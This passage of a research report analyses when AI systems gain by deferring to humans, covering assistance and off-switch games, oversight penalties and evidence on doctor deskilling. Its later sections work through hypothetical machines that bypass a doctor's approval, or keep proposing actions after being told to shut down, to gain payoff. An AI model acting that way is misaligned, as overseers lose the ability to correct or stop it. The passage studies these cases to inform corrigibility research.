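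Polanyi explains this by distinguishing between attending to something and relying on it. A doctor attends to the illness and relies on many small signs that point to it. She can turn her attention to the signs, but then she begins to lose sight of the illness. Some signs may be too slight for her to notice at all.

He also cites experiments by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The people came to expect a shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked which they were. Someone trying to predict the shocks would have done better to watch people's reactions than to rely on their answers.

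A doctor's verdict can be informative in the same way, even if she can't explain it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses a related assumption to measure how much explanations help people decide. When researchers can't observe everything a person knows, they can treat her decisions as an approximate summary of the information she used.

But a doctor doesn't stay useful permanently just because she can't explain what she knows. The experimenters could see the syllables, and a machine that saw both the syllables and the reactions would soon have learned which syllables came before a shock. A machine can learn a doctor's rule from her verdicts in the same way, as long as it can see the facts she applies the rule to, so the convergence argument doesn't require her to state the rule.

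| | Machine sees what she relies on | Machine doesn't see it, and it is new each time |
|---|---|---|
| She can report it | Her reports or past verdicts teach the machine her rule | The machine needs her report each time, but can decide for itself |
| She can't report it | Her past verdicts teach the machine her rule | Only her verdict conveys it, so D can stay positive |

Tacit knowledge matters here only because the doctor can't report it to the machine. If she relies on something that the machine can't see and she can't describe, her verdict is the only way for that information to affect what happens. The fact that her knowledge is tacit doesn't make her more accurate or hide anything from the machine.

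Many people could report part of what they know. A doctor who can't explain her worry about a patient may still know how strong it is. Suppose p = 0.7 and her overall skill is 0.8. She feels sure in half of all cases and is right in 95% of those, compared with 65% of the rest. Ceding control to her in every case gives D = 0.1. If she also says whether she feels sure, the machine can follow her when she does and use its own guess when she doesn't, which raises the gain to 0.125. Even this small report gives the machine a reason to overrule her in half of all cases.

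### Better sensors and more data

One objection is that the cue is private only because of the machine's current equipment. A camera could record the patient's face, and with enough recordings the machine would learn to recognise the greyness. The reason to defer would then be temporary, lasting only until the machine had learned the cue.

More data and better sensors need to be considered separately. With a million more records of the kind it already has, the machine could establish very precisely that 70% of patients like this one do well at home, but not which ones. If greyness tends to go with a certain blood result, the records will contain part of the cue, and the machine will learn to use it. Once it has learned everything it can about the next patient from such records, adding more won't change D.

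The objection is right that a better sensor can lower the floor, because it changes the information the machine has. If a camera captured everything the doctor notices, her observation would be redundant and the machine would not need to wait for her. A sensor can also lower the floor without capturing what she notices. Suppose again that p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, and the hospital installs a sensor whose mistakes are independent of hers. If the sensor is right 74% of the time, D falls from 0.3 to 0.06. If it is right 85% of the time, D falls to −0.05, even though the machine still has no access to her observation.

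Polanyi might answer that nobody would know which sensor to install, because the doctor can't say what she relies on. He describes how the spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold but recognised him in a film that showed him walking. The photographs lacked something Fuchs needed, and presumably he couldn't have said beforehand what it was.

But the story also supports the objection, because the film did contain the missing cue. A machine trained on thousands of films and their viewers' verdicts might learn which movements matter without anyone naming them. Polanyi claims that studies of skilled movement are always incomplete, since nobody acquires a skill just by learning its fragments. That claim is about how people learn, and it doesn't show that a recording lacks the information.

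The machine can still have reason to defer to the doctor about some patients even if it is more accurate than she is overall. A sensor that is right 85% of the time may be right 99% of the time about half the patients and only 71% of the time about the rest. If the machine can tell these groups apart, D is still 0.09 for the second group, so the machine has reason to defer to the doctor about those patients.

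*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes this point in general terms. Progress on a fixed benchmark shows that an AI system's signal has become more valuable on its own. For a system that assists someone, the joint value of its signal and hers is usually what matters. A new model might double its lead over doctors on a test without learning to detect anything that they notice and the previous model missed. Or it might barely improve on the test and still make the doctors' observations redundant.

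Designers can estimate how much the expert's verdict adds by comparing how well an ideal decision-maker would do with the machine's data alone and with both the data and her verdict. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) develops a measure of this kind, which gives the value of a signal beyond the information already in someone's decisions. Designers would have to repeat the comparison each time the machine gained a new sensor, and only evidence from real experts can show how often their verdicts would add anything.

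The incentive to defer therefore lasts "for ever" only if the person keeps seeing something useful that the machine can't see or infer, and that she can't pass on. Watching her for longer doesn't make the incentive end sooner, but giving the machine another sensor, such as a camera, might.

### When a better-informed person hears fewer questions

A machine that defers because a person sees something it doesn't will not always defer more if she sees more. Garber and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 4.9. Their example is a variant of the File Deletion Game with three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code. As before, only the assistant can see which type of code it has.

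| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the person sees only the first digit of the version number. She stops the code if the digit is 1, because running either type of code then loses on average, and allows it if the digit is 2. The assistant does best by always waiting for her, which gives an expected payoff of 1.

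When she can see the full version number, the best plan is for her to stop the code on version 1.0 and allow it on 1.1 and 2.0. The assistant asks her only when it has code B and runs code A immediately. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, but the assistant now asks her half as often.

The reason is that in version 1.1 the right answer depends on the code, which she can't see. She allows it because doing so gains more with code B than it loses with code A. This makes her a better judge of code B but a worse judge of code A. With code A, waiting for her used to be worth 1 on average and is now worth only 1/3, while running it immediately is worth 2/3.

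An assistant that never asked would get 1/2 in this game. The person's information therefore adds 1/2 when she sees one digit and 5/6 when she sees the whole number. She contributes more in the second case, even though she answers fewer questions, so how often a machine defers is a poor measure of how much it gains from deferring. If the assistant could tell her which type of code it had, it could go back to deferring every time, and the payoff would rise further, to 5/3.

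Often a machine can pass on only some of its information, and the selection has to be made without access to the person's private observations. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) shows that if a selection of facts would be best for a sophisticated person with no private information, it also gives the best worst-case result across all the private information she might have. This guarantee doesn't extend to a naive person.

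A question can itself convey information. In the original File Deletion Game, a person who knows how her assistant works can infer that the code is modern from the fact that the assistant asked her. She would give the same answers there without the inference.

In Tong's warehouse, ceding control to the operator is useful only if she understands why the robot is asking. The robot's grasp is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that it isn't, so by her estimate the grasp is worth 49 on average. If she treats the robot's question as routine, she says yes and the shelf may collapse. She says no if she knows that the robot asks only when something is wrong.

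Garber and colleagues also prove that designers who show a machine less to keep it deferential can make it defer less. In their example, an assistant offers to fix all the bugs in a program, and only the programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert. An assistant that can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs asks her unless there are many, and the expected payoff is 11/6. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few, and the expected payoff falls to 5/3. They built these examples to show that the effects are possible, and don't know how often such cases arise in practice.

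## A person whose skill or judgment changes

So far, the hidden fact about a person has either stayed the same for years or been new in every case. But much of what matters about people changes gradually. A doctor may become more cautious after a bad winter, or lose some of her skill after a year away from the wards. What the machine learned about her last month is still useful, but a little less so each day.

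### A taste that drifts

When Alice's taste in hotels was fixed, D in a close call fell from 0.40 to 0.04 after Rob took 99 readings of her taste, each with a random error of variance 1.

Now suppose her taste takes a random step between readings, with variance v = 0.01, so a typical step is 0.1. The drift calculations below are original to this report.

Let P be the variance of Rob's belief just before a reading. The reading reduces it to P/(P + 1), and the next step in Alice's taste adds v. The variance stops falling when the two effects balance:

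P = P/(P + 1) + v, which gives P = ½(v + √(v² + 4v)).

With v = 0.01, P settles near 0.105. If Rob's best estimate is 0 and Alice is perfectly rational, D levels off near 0.13. Half of Rob's estimate then comes from the last seven readings, because Alice's taste has changed since the older ones.

| Variance of each step (v) | Variance before each reading settles at | D at mean 0 settles at |
|---|---|---|
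| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.072 |
| 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.129 |
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.243 |

The floor depends only weakly on the speed of the drift. When v is small, P is close to √v, so D is roughly 0.4 times the fourth root of v. If v is a hundred times smaller, the floor is still almost a third as high.

These figures are for a close call, where Rob's estimate is 0. If the estimate is 0.5, D is only about 0.009. That is still more than a million times its value in the same situation when Alice's taste was fixed, which was five billionths.

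Drift in the doctor's tolerance for risk makes her verdicts worth more over many cases. Suppose her threshold takes the same random steps but also moves 2% of the way back to its usual level between patients, so that it stays within 1 of that level about 95% of the time. With risk scores spread evenly from −2 to 2, D stays at an average of about 0.011 per patient. Over patients 100 to 1,000, her verdicts are worth about 10 in total, compared with 0.29 when her threshold was fixed and 81 when she had a new private cue for each patient.

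### Whether the right answer moves with her

This floor exists only if the best action changes when the person changes. A change in Alice's taste meets this condition almost by definition, since a hotel she has stopped liking is worth less to her. A change in a doctor's threshold may not meet it, because she might have become more cautious after one patient's death upset her, rather than because a new infection is going round.

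If the right threshold always stays at her usual level and only her own threshold varies around it, a machine that has learned the usual level would lose about 0.032 per patient by ceding control, instead of gaining 0.011. Her verdicts would look exactly the same in both cases, so the machine would have to find out how the patients fared to tell the cases apart.

A machine that wrongly assumes the doctor's threshold is fixed weights old and new readings equally, so its estimate settles on her long-run average. After 1,000 readings, it calculates a variance of 0.001 and an average gain from deferring, D, of about 0.0001. If the right threshold moves with hers, the true average gain is about 0.032, some 250 times as much. The machine would stop deferring if her occasional slips reduced the gain by 0.001 per patient.

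More data of the same kind only make the machine more confident in its outdated view of her. It could notice that her behaviour fits its model badly, because the readings scatter around its estimate with a variance of about 1.25 instead of 1. But a machine that also estimates how noisy she is could attribute the extra scatter to carelessness and trust her even less. To avoid this, it could check whether its prediction errors keep going in the same direction. If a doctor has become more cautious, its predictions will be off in the same direction for weeks, whereas careless slips cause errors in both directions.

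### A person still finding out what she likes

Alice's judgment can also change because she is learning. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a robot that helps someone who doesn't yet know her own preferences. In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and learns about an option only by trying it.

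Suppose Alice has moved to a new city with four restaurants nearby. Each evening she names one, Rob books it or a different one, and she eats there and learns how much she likes it. Rob sees which restaurant she names but never learns how the meal was. The restaurants stay the same as Alice learns more about them.

If Alice already knew the best restaurant and named it more often than any other, Rob could book her most frequent choice. The regret, which is the total loss compared with always going to the best restaurant, would then stay finite however long they continued. If Alice is still learning which restaurant is best, this method can fail permanently. She might have a bad first meal at the best restaurant and never name it again, and Rob would keep booking her second choice forever.

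Rob can avoid this if she names the restaurant with the best record so far more often than any other. Chan and colleagues prove that the share of evenings in the wrong restaurant then falls to zero if Rob books every restaurant now and then, but less and less often, and books her most frequent choice the rest of the time. The condition on her choices is sufficient but not necessary.

A further proof shows that her requests must carry enough information. For Rob to be wrong about the best of four restaurants at most 10% of the time, her requests must contain at least 0.8 bits of information about which one is best.

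The experiments simulated people learning to choose among four options over 50 rounds. Each option gave a reward of 1 with a fixed, unknown probability and otherwise 0. For each way of learning, Chan and colleagues trained one robot on the correct model of the person and another on a person who already knew the best option but sometimes made mistakes. The table shows the change in total reward compared with no help.

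| How the person learns | Robot has the correct model | Robot assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option so far, with some random tries | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

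The robot that ignored learning did harm in four of the five cases. The small loss in the last row of the middle column comes from imperfect training, because a robot can always match a person's performance by copying her requests.

A person who does better alone may also be harder to help. Someone who repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss does poorly alone, because they keep returning to bad options. But each request they make reveals whether the last round was a win or a loss, so a robot that sees only the requests can work out every reward. With help, this person's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner working alone. Across a range of strategies, the more a person's first five choices revealed about the best option, the lower the regret with help (a correlation of −0.82).

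In a variant closer to the off-switch game, the robot moves first and either chooses for the person or lets her choose, and it sees her choices only when it lets her make them. The trained robot began by trying the options itself so that she could learn about them. It then let her choose for a while, and finally took over and picked what it believed to be her favourite. The reason to defer to her rose and then fell, because her choices were little better than guesses at first and the robot knew what she had learned by the end.

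Alice makes a new private observation every evening when she eats, but these observations don't give Rob a lasting reason to defer to her. They all concern the same four restaurants, whose average quality is fixed, and she and Rob are both learning it. Once she has finished learning, she is an ordinary person with a fixed type who sometimes makes mistakes, and the convergence argument applies to her. If the restaurants kept changing cooks, or she kept changing her mind about fish, she would never finish learning, and Rob would have to go back to letting her choose.

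Chan and colleagues did not test real people. Their results also depend heavily on the model of learning, since a robot trained on one kind of learner often made things worse for another.

### Being asked less often

In these examples, the person changes for reasons unrelated to the machine. But how often the machine defers can also change her skill, because a doctor who decides fewer cases gets less practice.

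A small calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a doctor is right 60% of the time if she decides no patients' discharges and 90% of the time if she decides them all, with her accuracy rising linearly with the share she decides. As in the earlier example, the machine's p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and payoffs are +1 and −1.

At first, D is positive for the 80% of patients whose p lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so the machine lets her decide for those patients and handles the rest. With less practice, her skill slips to 0.84. If the machine measures this correctly, it now lets her decide for only 68% of patients, and her skill slips further. The process settles when she decides for half the patients and is right 75% of the time.

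| What the machine does | Share she decides | Her skill in the long run | Average gain over the machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedes control whenever D is positive today | 50% | 0.75 | 0.063 |
| Goes on assuming that her skill is 0.9 | 80% | 0.84 | 0.112 |
| Always cedes control | 100% | 0.90 | 0.150 |

The machine in the first row makes the best decision for every patient but gets the worst result. The machine in the second row does better because its outdated estimate of her skill keeps her in practice.

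That is partly luck, and some patients are worse off for it. For a patient with p = 0.88, the machine in the second row calculates D as 0.02 when it is really −0.04. An outdated estimate of her skill can therefore make the machine defer too much, whereas an outdated estimate of her threshold made it defer too little. If her skill had grown instead, the machine would underestimate it and overrule her too often.

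A machine that planned ahead would count her future skill as part of the value of asking. It could ask for her verdict on every patient but overrule her in the clearest cases, which gives a gain of 0.16, slightly better than always ceding control. That gain depends on her time being free, and on her learning as much from giving a verdict the machine may ignore as from giving one it must follow.

### Do doctors lose skill when they work with AI?

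The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. Whether an examination used the tool depended on the date, so the same doctors continued to do some examinations without it.

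The study, in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compares 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI tool arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. When they used the tool in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than their rate without it in the first period.

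The comparison is not randomised, and it overlaps with Poland's suspension of its screening programme in January 2022, which freed places for other patients. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

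Budzyń and colleagues also mention that the highest detection rates may have been high partly by chance. The centres with those rates had the largest falls, as one would expect in that case. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed. In their reply to letters about the study, they describe it as a way of generating hypotheses.

Later studies have not confirmed the drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI tool. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

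| | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times their odds in the first, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval is consistent with a modest decline, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, if the two measures are comparable.

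Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the doctors in their own study had stopped. They suggest that the loss may be real but fade once doctors stop using the tool. That fits Osmani's idea of a change in habits better than it fits a loss of ability.

A Japanese study complicates this explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) tracked doctors at one hospital for three years while half its rooms had an AI tool. Like the Polish doctors, they kept alternating between working with and without AI, but their detection rate without it did not decline. Doctors who started with high rates improved. But people tend to improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss caused by the tool.

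So the evidence that working with AI makes doctors worse is weak, at least for colonoscopy. It is also only indirect evidence about deference, because these tools just marked areas on the screen and the doctors still made every decision. Doctors would get far less practice if a system discharged most patients without human review, but none of these studies tested such a system.

Doctors disagree about whether losing a skill would matter. Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine quoted in Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, notes that the stethoscope also made older skills obsolete. The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad replies that AI is different because it needs long-term human supervision. An algorithm learns from data collected at one moment, so its performance can also decline as the world changes. If it does, a hospital may need a doctor's skills most after she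 has stopped practising them.

### Machines that try to raise human skill

In one of the letters about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that doctors will practise some tasks less and argue that hospitals should choose which ones. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. Separate records would also give a machine an up-to-date estimate of q.

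A more ambitious approach is to build a machine to make the person better at the task. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, built a coach for people learning to fly a racing drone in a simulator. The coach mixes an expert program's commands with the learner's own and adjusts how much it helps from moment to moment. It can't measure the learner's skill directly, so it estimates it from how fast she gets through each gate.

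The learner wants to fly well now, with the coach's help, while the coach's goal is for her to fly well without that help. Wang and colleagues conclude that coaching is not an assistance game, because the person and the machine no longer share one payoff. They would arguably share one if the learner cared enough about flying well next month.

The researchers trained the coach on simulated learners whose skill could rise after a success or a failure, and could fall after a success achieved with help. They randomly assigned 33 people to this coach, to one that reduced its help on a fixed schedule, or to a copilot that corrected errors as little as possible. Everyone flew two laps alone before and after about 40 minutes of training.

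| | Reduction in lap time | Fewer failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Coach that adapts to the learner | 27.9% | 3.52 |
| Help fades on a fixed schedule | 11.3% | 2.00 |
| Copilot that corrects errors | 6.2% | 1.11 |

Learners with the adaptive coach improved significantly on both measures, but the differences between the groups were not significant, with p-values between 0.09 and 0.16 and only 11 people in each group. No group practised without AI, so some of the improvement may be what anyone would gain from 40 minutes of flying. Wang and colleagues interpret the results as support for their coach, and the results do lean that way, but a larger trial could easily produce different ones.

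Because D rises with q, a machine that coached the doctor well would have reason to let her decide in more cases, which is the opposite of the effect of taking over from her. It would also have to stop using her old record to judge her present skill.

The coach in this study accepted crashes in a simulator so that she could improve. If a hospital system let a doctor decide cases that the system judged better than the doctor did, patients' health would suffer. Van de Sande and colleagues list simulation as one way to practise without AI, which would avoid that harm if skill maintained on simulated cases carries over to real ones.

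## An AI that needs permission and pays to ask

Most of the machines so far could ask without reducing the payoff. In practice, a doctor has to stop what she is doing, read the proposal and think about it while the patient waits. Suppose each question reduces the payoff by c. The machine then has reason to defer only when D is greater than c.

When questions were free, the perfectly rational doctor with a fixed tolerance for risk always had something left to offer, although the cases in which she mattered became rarer. After n readings of her tolerance, D is about 0.4/√(n + 1) for a patient right at the threshold and smaller for everyone else. If c is 0.01, even a patient at the threshold is no longer worth asking about after about 1,600 patients. By then the machine has asked her about roughly 23 of them, and it never asks again. Halving c would double the number of questions and quadruple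 the time until the last one, but the machine would still eventually stop asking.

If a doctor has a new private cue for each patient, the machine keeps asking her about patients for whom q − max(p, 1 − p) is greater than c, the penalty for asking. With q = 0.8, c = 0.01 and p spread evenly between 0 and 1, it asks about 58% of patients, however long it has worked with her. With the same q, it would never ask her if c were 0.3 or more.

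The case where Alice's taste drifts falls in between. When her taste drifted with a variance of 0.001 per step, D in a close call levelled off at 0.072, so Rob would keep asking if the penalty for a question were 0.05 but not if it were 0.1. If her answers were Rob's only source of information, though, its uncertainty would grow while it wasn't asking, and eventually a close call would be worth asking about again.

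A cost of asking can also make a mistake permanent. The doctor in the earlier example was right nine times in ten about one kind of patient. After her first verdict D is zero, so a machine that considers only today's patient asks once and stops. There is a 10% chance that this verdict was wrong, and the machine would then be wrong about every later patient without finding out. Two more verdicts would cost 0.02 and add 0.072 to the expected value of each later patient, because they might both contradict the first. A machine that plans ahead would therefore ask for more. With 1,000 patients to come, it would stop at the latest when she had given one verdict six more times than the other, because resolving its remaining doubt would then be worth less than one question costs.

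### Many small questions

*CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile*, by Freedman and Gleave, lists three assumptions behind the off-switch result: feedback is free, there is only one round, and the person is rational. If feedback is not free, a robot that already knows U is no longer indifferent about asking, so it acts alone.

The assumptions also interact. People judge long plans badly, so Freedman and Gleave suggest that a robot might ask about one small step at a time, but the number of questions then grows in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose a plan is worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a person judges it correctly 75% of the time. One question about the whole plan gains 0.25 − c. If the plan splits into ten independent steps worth +0.1 or −0.1 each, and she judges each step correctly 95% of the time, ten questions gain 0.45 − 10c. Asking about each step is better only if c is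 less than about 0.022.

Freedman and Gleave's example is a household robot that asks whether to switch itself off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. This robot would be safe but practically useless. The best robot would sometimes act without asking, even while uncertain, and would still switch off if told to. They are unsure whether to call that robot corrigible. A commenter on the post questions whether small steps are easier to judge, since nobody could say whether a particular string of bits is safe to send over the internet.

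### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) describes a game in which asking carries a penalty. An AI system has a fixed plan of action, which nobody retrains. At each step, it either plays (carries out the next step of the plan) or asks. At the same time, the person decides whether to trust it or oversee it.

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | The planned step | The planned step |
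| AI asks | The planned step | The person's correction, which may be a shutdown |

The off-switch game is nearly the special case of this game in which there is only one step, shutdown is the only correction, and the person sees U but the AI does not. Playing then corresponds to acting at once, and asking corresponds to proposing an action and waiting. The match is inexact because the AI in the off-switch game can also switch itself off. Tong, whose warehouse game builds on this one, instead describes the off-switch game as the case where the person has only one possible type. That seems wrong, or at least incomplete, because an AI that knew her type would know her goal, and the incentive to defer in the off-switch game came from not knowing it.

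Overman and Bayati give the AI a reason to ask that doesn't depend on uncertainty about what the person wants. In their first experiment, both players receive the same reward: −50 for an unsafe step, −0.1 when the AI asks, −0.1 when the person oversees, and −0.05 for each step taken. Ignoring any detour, asking raises the expected reward whenever the planned step has more than a 0.4% chance of being unsafe. The AI learns by trial and error where this is the case, and more learning doesn't remove the reason to ask there.

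In the experiment, the AI planned the quickest paths to a goal on a simulated map, and the researchers then put lava on three stretches of its route. As the two simulated players learned, the rate of unsafe steps fell from about 15% to zero. The players asked and oversaw about half the time at first, then settled at 28.2%.

The simulated person could recognise danger but could not find the best way round it, so each correction was a random safe step. If the AI had been allowed to take a random safe step itself, it could have avoided the 0.2 penalty for each correction. It kept asking because its only alternative was to continue with the plan.

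A second experiment used language models in 144 scenarios involving tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user wants a smart lock to let in everyone invited to a party, starting at 8 pm, but doesn't say which emails count as invitations or when access should end. The AI's expected reward is negative if it asks at every step or never asks, and positive if it asks only about those two missing details. After training, the AI asked at about 99% of risky steps and 4% of safe ones.

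A language model also played the person, and the rules made every overseen step safe. The result therefore shows that two models can learn when to use a check that carries a penalty, but not whether a real overseer would catch the problem.

### When the robot knows about the shelf

In Tong's warehouse, only the robot knows whether the shelf is sound, and only the operator knows how much she cares about an accident. Both facts stay fixed. As before, the robot's grasp is worth 430 to a careful operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't.

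Let h be the operator's probability that the shelf is hazardous, which starts at 0.30. Let w be the robot's probability that she is the careful type, which starts at 0.5. The other type of operator would never want the grasp stopped. Asking a question lowers the payoff by 100, and overseeing doesn't lower it.

Suppose both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. A careful operator who hears a question will then stop the grasp. Compared with always going ahead, asking gains

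h × (w × 840 − 100) = 0.30 × (420 − 100) = 96.

Asking is worthwhile whenever w is above 100/840, or about 0.12. The value of h affects how much the robot gains on average but not whether it should ask, because the operator learns about the hazard from the question itself.

An operator who treats the question as routine says yes, because she stops the grasp only if h is above 430/1,270, or about 0.34. The robot can foresee this, so it saves the 100 and goes ahead without asking on a shelf that it knows will collapse. The 96 is lost because the operator doesn't know what a question means, even though the robot has all the information it needs about the shelf.

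### What happens over many rounds

Tong studies two ways out of this failure. In one, the robot keeps grasping and the operator learns from the results. As noted earlier, she eventually discovers a hazard this way, and by Proposition 3, the expected number of grasps before she passes her threshold is finite. That number depends on how far she is from the threshold and how clearly each result distinguishes a bad shelf from a good one. If bad results followed 60% of grasps from a bad shelf and 40% from a good one, and her threshold stayed at 0.34, she would need five grasps on average.

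In the warehouse, one is enough, because every possible result takes her past 0.34. Nine times in ten, the accident itself reveals the hazard. The rest of the time, the shelf later shows some instability, which is twice as likely if the shelf is bad, so h rises to 0.46.

The other way out, if the shelf is hazardous, is for the robot to ask in every round. In Proposition 4, the operator decides whether to oversee before she takes the question into account, so the first question comes too late to affect her choice in that round. From the second round on, she knows about the hazard. This plan does better than always playing if w is above 100/(840δ), where δ is the factor by which the team discounts each later round. With δ = 0.9, w must be above about 0.13.

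The proposition compares asking only with playing for ever. Tong leaves open how it compares with playing until the operator has learned enough and asking after that, but the warehouse figures settle it for this example. If the shelf is hazardous and the operator careful, the expected payoffs are:

| | First round | Each later round |
|---|---|---|
| Robot asks, and she understands at once | −100 | −100 |
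| Robot asks, and she responds from the next round | −940 | −100 |
| Robot plays once, then asks | −840 | −100 |
| Robot always plays | −840 | −840 |

The delayed signal is worse than letting the first accident happen, because the robot is penalized for asking and the accident still happens. Asking prevents the accident only if the operator understands the question immediately.

### Asking with nothing left to learn

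Once a careful operator has stopped the grasp, the robot knows her type, because the other type would have allowed it. She knows about the shelf, so neither has anything left to learn from the other. But if the same grasp comes up again, the robot will ask, she will stop it, and the team will lose another 100. This repeats every round, and Tong notes that the team can do no better with a careful operator.

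The robot keeps asking because its fixed plan proposes the grasp again each round, a stop applies only to that round, and the robot can only play or ask. It loses 100 by asking and 840 by playing. If it could cancel the grasp itself, it would lose nothing by doing so, and after the first stop it would have no reason to ask her again.

The small model makes the effect of the rules easier to see. When asking is free, D is the smaller of two gains: p + q − 1 over switching off, and q − p over acting at once. If the rules remove one alternative, only the comparison with the other remains. For a doctor with q = 0.9, asking gains:

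| p | Machine may act, stop or ask | Machine may not act without approval | Machine may not stop an action itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | −0.09 | 0.89 | −0.09 |

The warehouse robot is in the last column because it never needed permission to act, and the operator couldn't override it if it acted without asking. A hospital system that needs a doctor's signature for every discharge is in the second-to-last column. Even if it had learned everything about the doctor, it would ask about a patient who was almost certainly ready to go home, because the patient can't leave until the doctor signs.

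Deference can therefore depend on who is allowed to act rather than on what the machine still has to learn. This is an advantage if the machine's beliefs are wrong. The robot that knew only about hotel prices calculated that it had no reason to obey Alice, and more orders from her would never have changed that. A rule requiring her approval for every booking would still have kept her in control.

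But the rule doesn't improve the doctor's verdict. A doctor who signs everything satisfies it without protecting anyone. Overman and Bayati mention this kind of unwarranted trust as one way people can lose control of an AI system that never resists them.

### Whether the machine keeps to the rule

The obvious objection is that such a rule holds only if the machine can't get around it or won't try. By its own estimate, the machine can sometimes do better by breaking the rule. If p = 0.99, q = 0.9 and asking reduces the payoff by c = 0.05, discharging the patient alone is worth 0.98 and asking is worth 0.84. The machine would gain c − D = 0.14 per patient by bypassing the doctor, or about 140 over 1,000 such patients. As the machine becomes more certain, D falls and this gain rises.

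Clark's argument about vetoes applies to a machine that expects to learn nothing from a veto and to have none of its errors corrected by it. A hospital system that was certain about a patient would be such a machine. The warehouse robot isn't, even after the first stop, because the operator's veto still prevents a loss of 840 that the robot can't prevent alone. The robot would save 100 a round if it found a way to cancel the grasp without asking. Neither Tong nor Overman and Bayati let the AI break the rules of the game, so their results can't show whether a machine would do so.

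Freedman and Gleave give an example in which the person can't enforce her decision. A robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth +1. It proposes the bad one, and she tells it to shut down. The robot does best by waiting for the next round and proposing the other action, because shutting down would give up the remaining 99 rounds. They suggest letting her answer "wait" as well. If she still chose "shut down", a robot that trusted her judgment would conclude that it had nothing better to offer and would have no reason to stay on.

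That repair again relies on what her answer conveys. Carey instead proposes a small, verified shutdown module, intended to make the machine unable to refuse. An older idea, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast with their own, is to change the machine's utility function so that the machine is indifferent to being switched off. This removes its reason to resist, but doesn't give it a reason to accept a loss in order to ask a question.

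Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes disabling the off switch among the machine's possible actions. The proposed machine ranks deference and a working switch above its task, so no gain on the task can outweigh them. It would accept the loss of 0.14 per patient even if it were certain what people wanted. The proof allows for small errors in learning these priorities. It doesn't cover a machine that learned a different ranking altogether, which would have reason to avoid the loss by skipping the doctor's signature.

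## Tests of whether real experts add information

The example assumed that the doctor has a private cue. Past cases can help show whether real experts have such cues. For each patient, a hospital has the file, the doctor's decision and the outcome. If the doctor's decisions predict outcomes among patients whose files look the same, she was using information that the files don't contain.

### Match, swap and compare

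Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turn this idea into a statistical test. Its null hypothesis is that the expert's decision and the outcome are independent once the recorded facts are held fixed. An expert who only applies a rule to the record satisfies this hypothesis, however clever the rule is. The test works as follows:

1. Match cases into pairs whose recorded facts are identical, or as close to identical as the data allow.
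2. Count the expert's mistakes across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two decisions but leave the outcomes alone. Then count the mistakes again.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, for example 1,000.
5. Find the share of these shuffled versions in which the expert does at least as well as she really did, breaking ties at random. This share is, in effect, the p-value.

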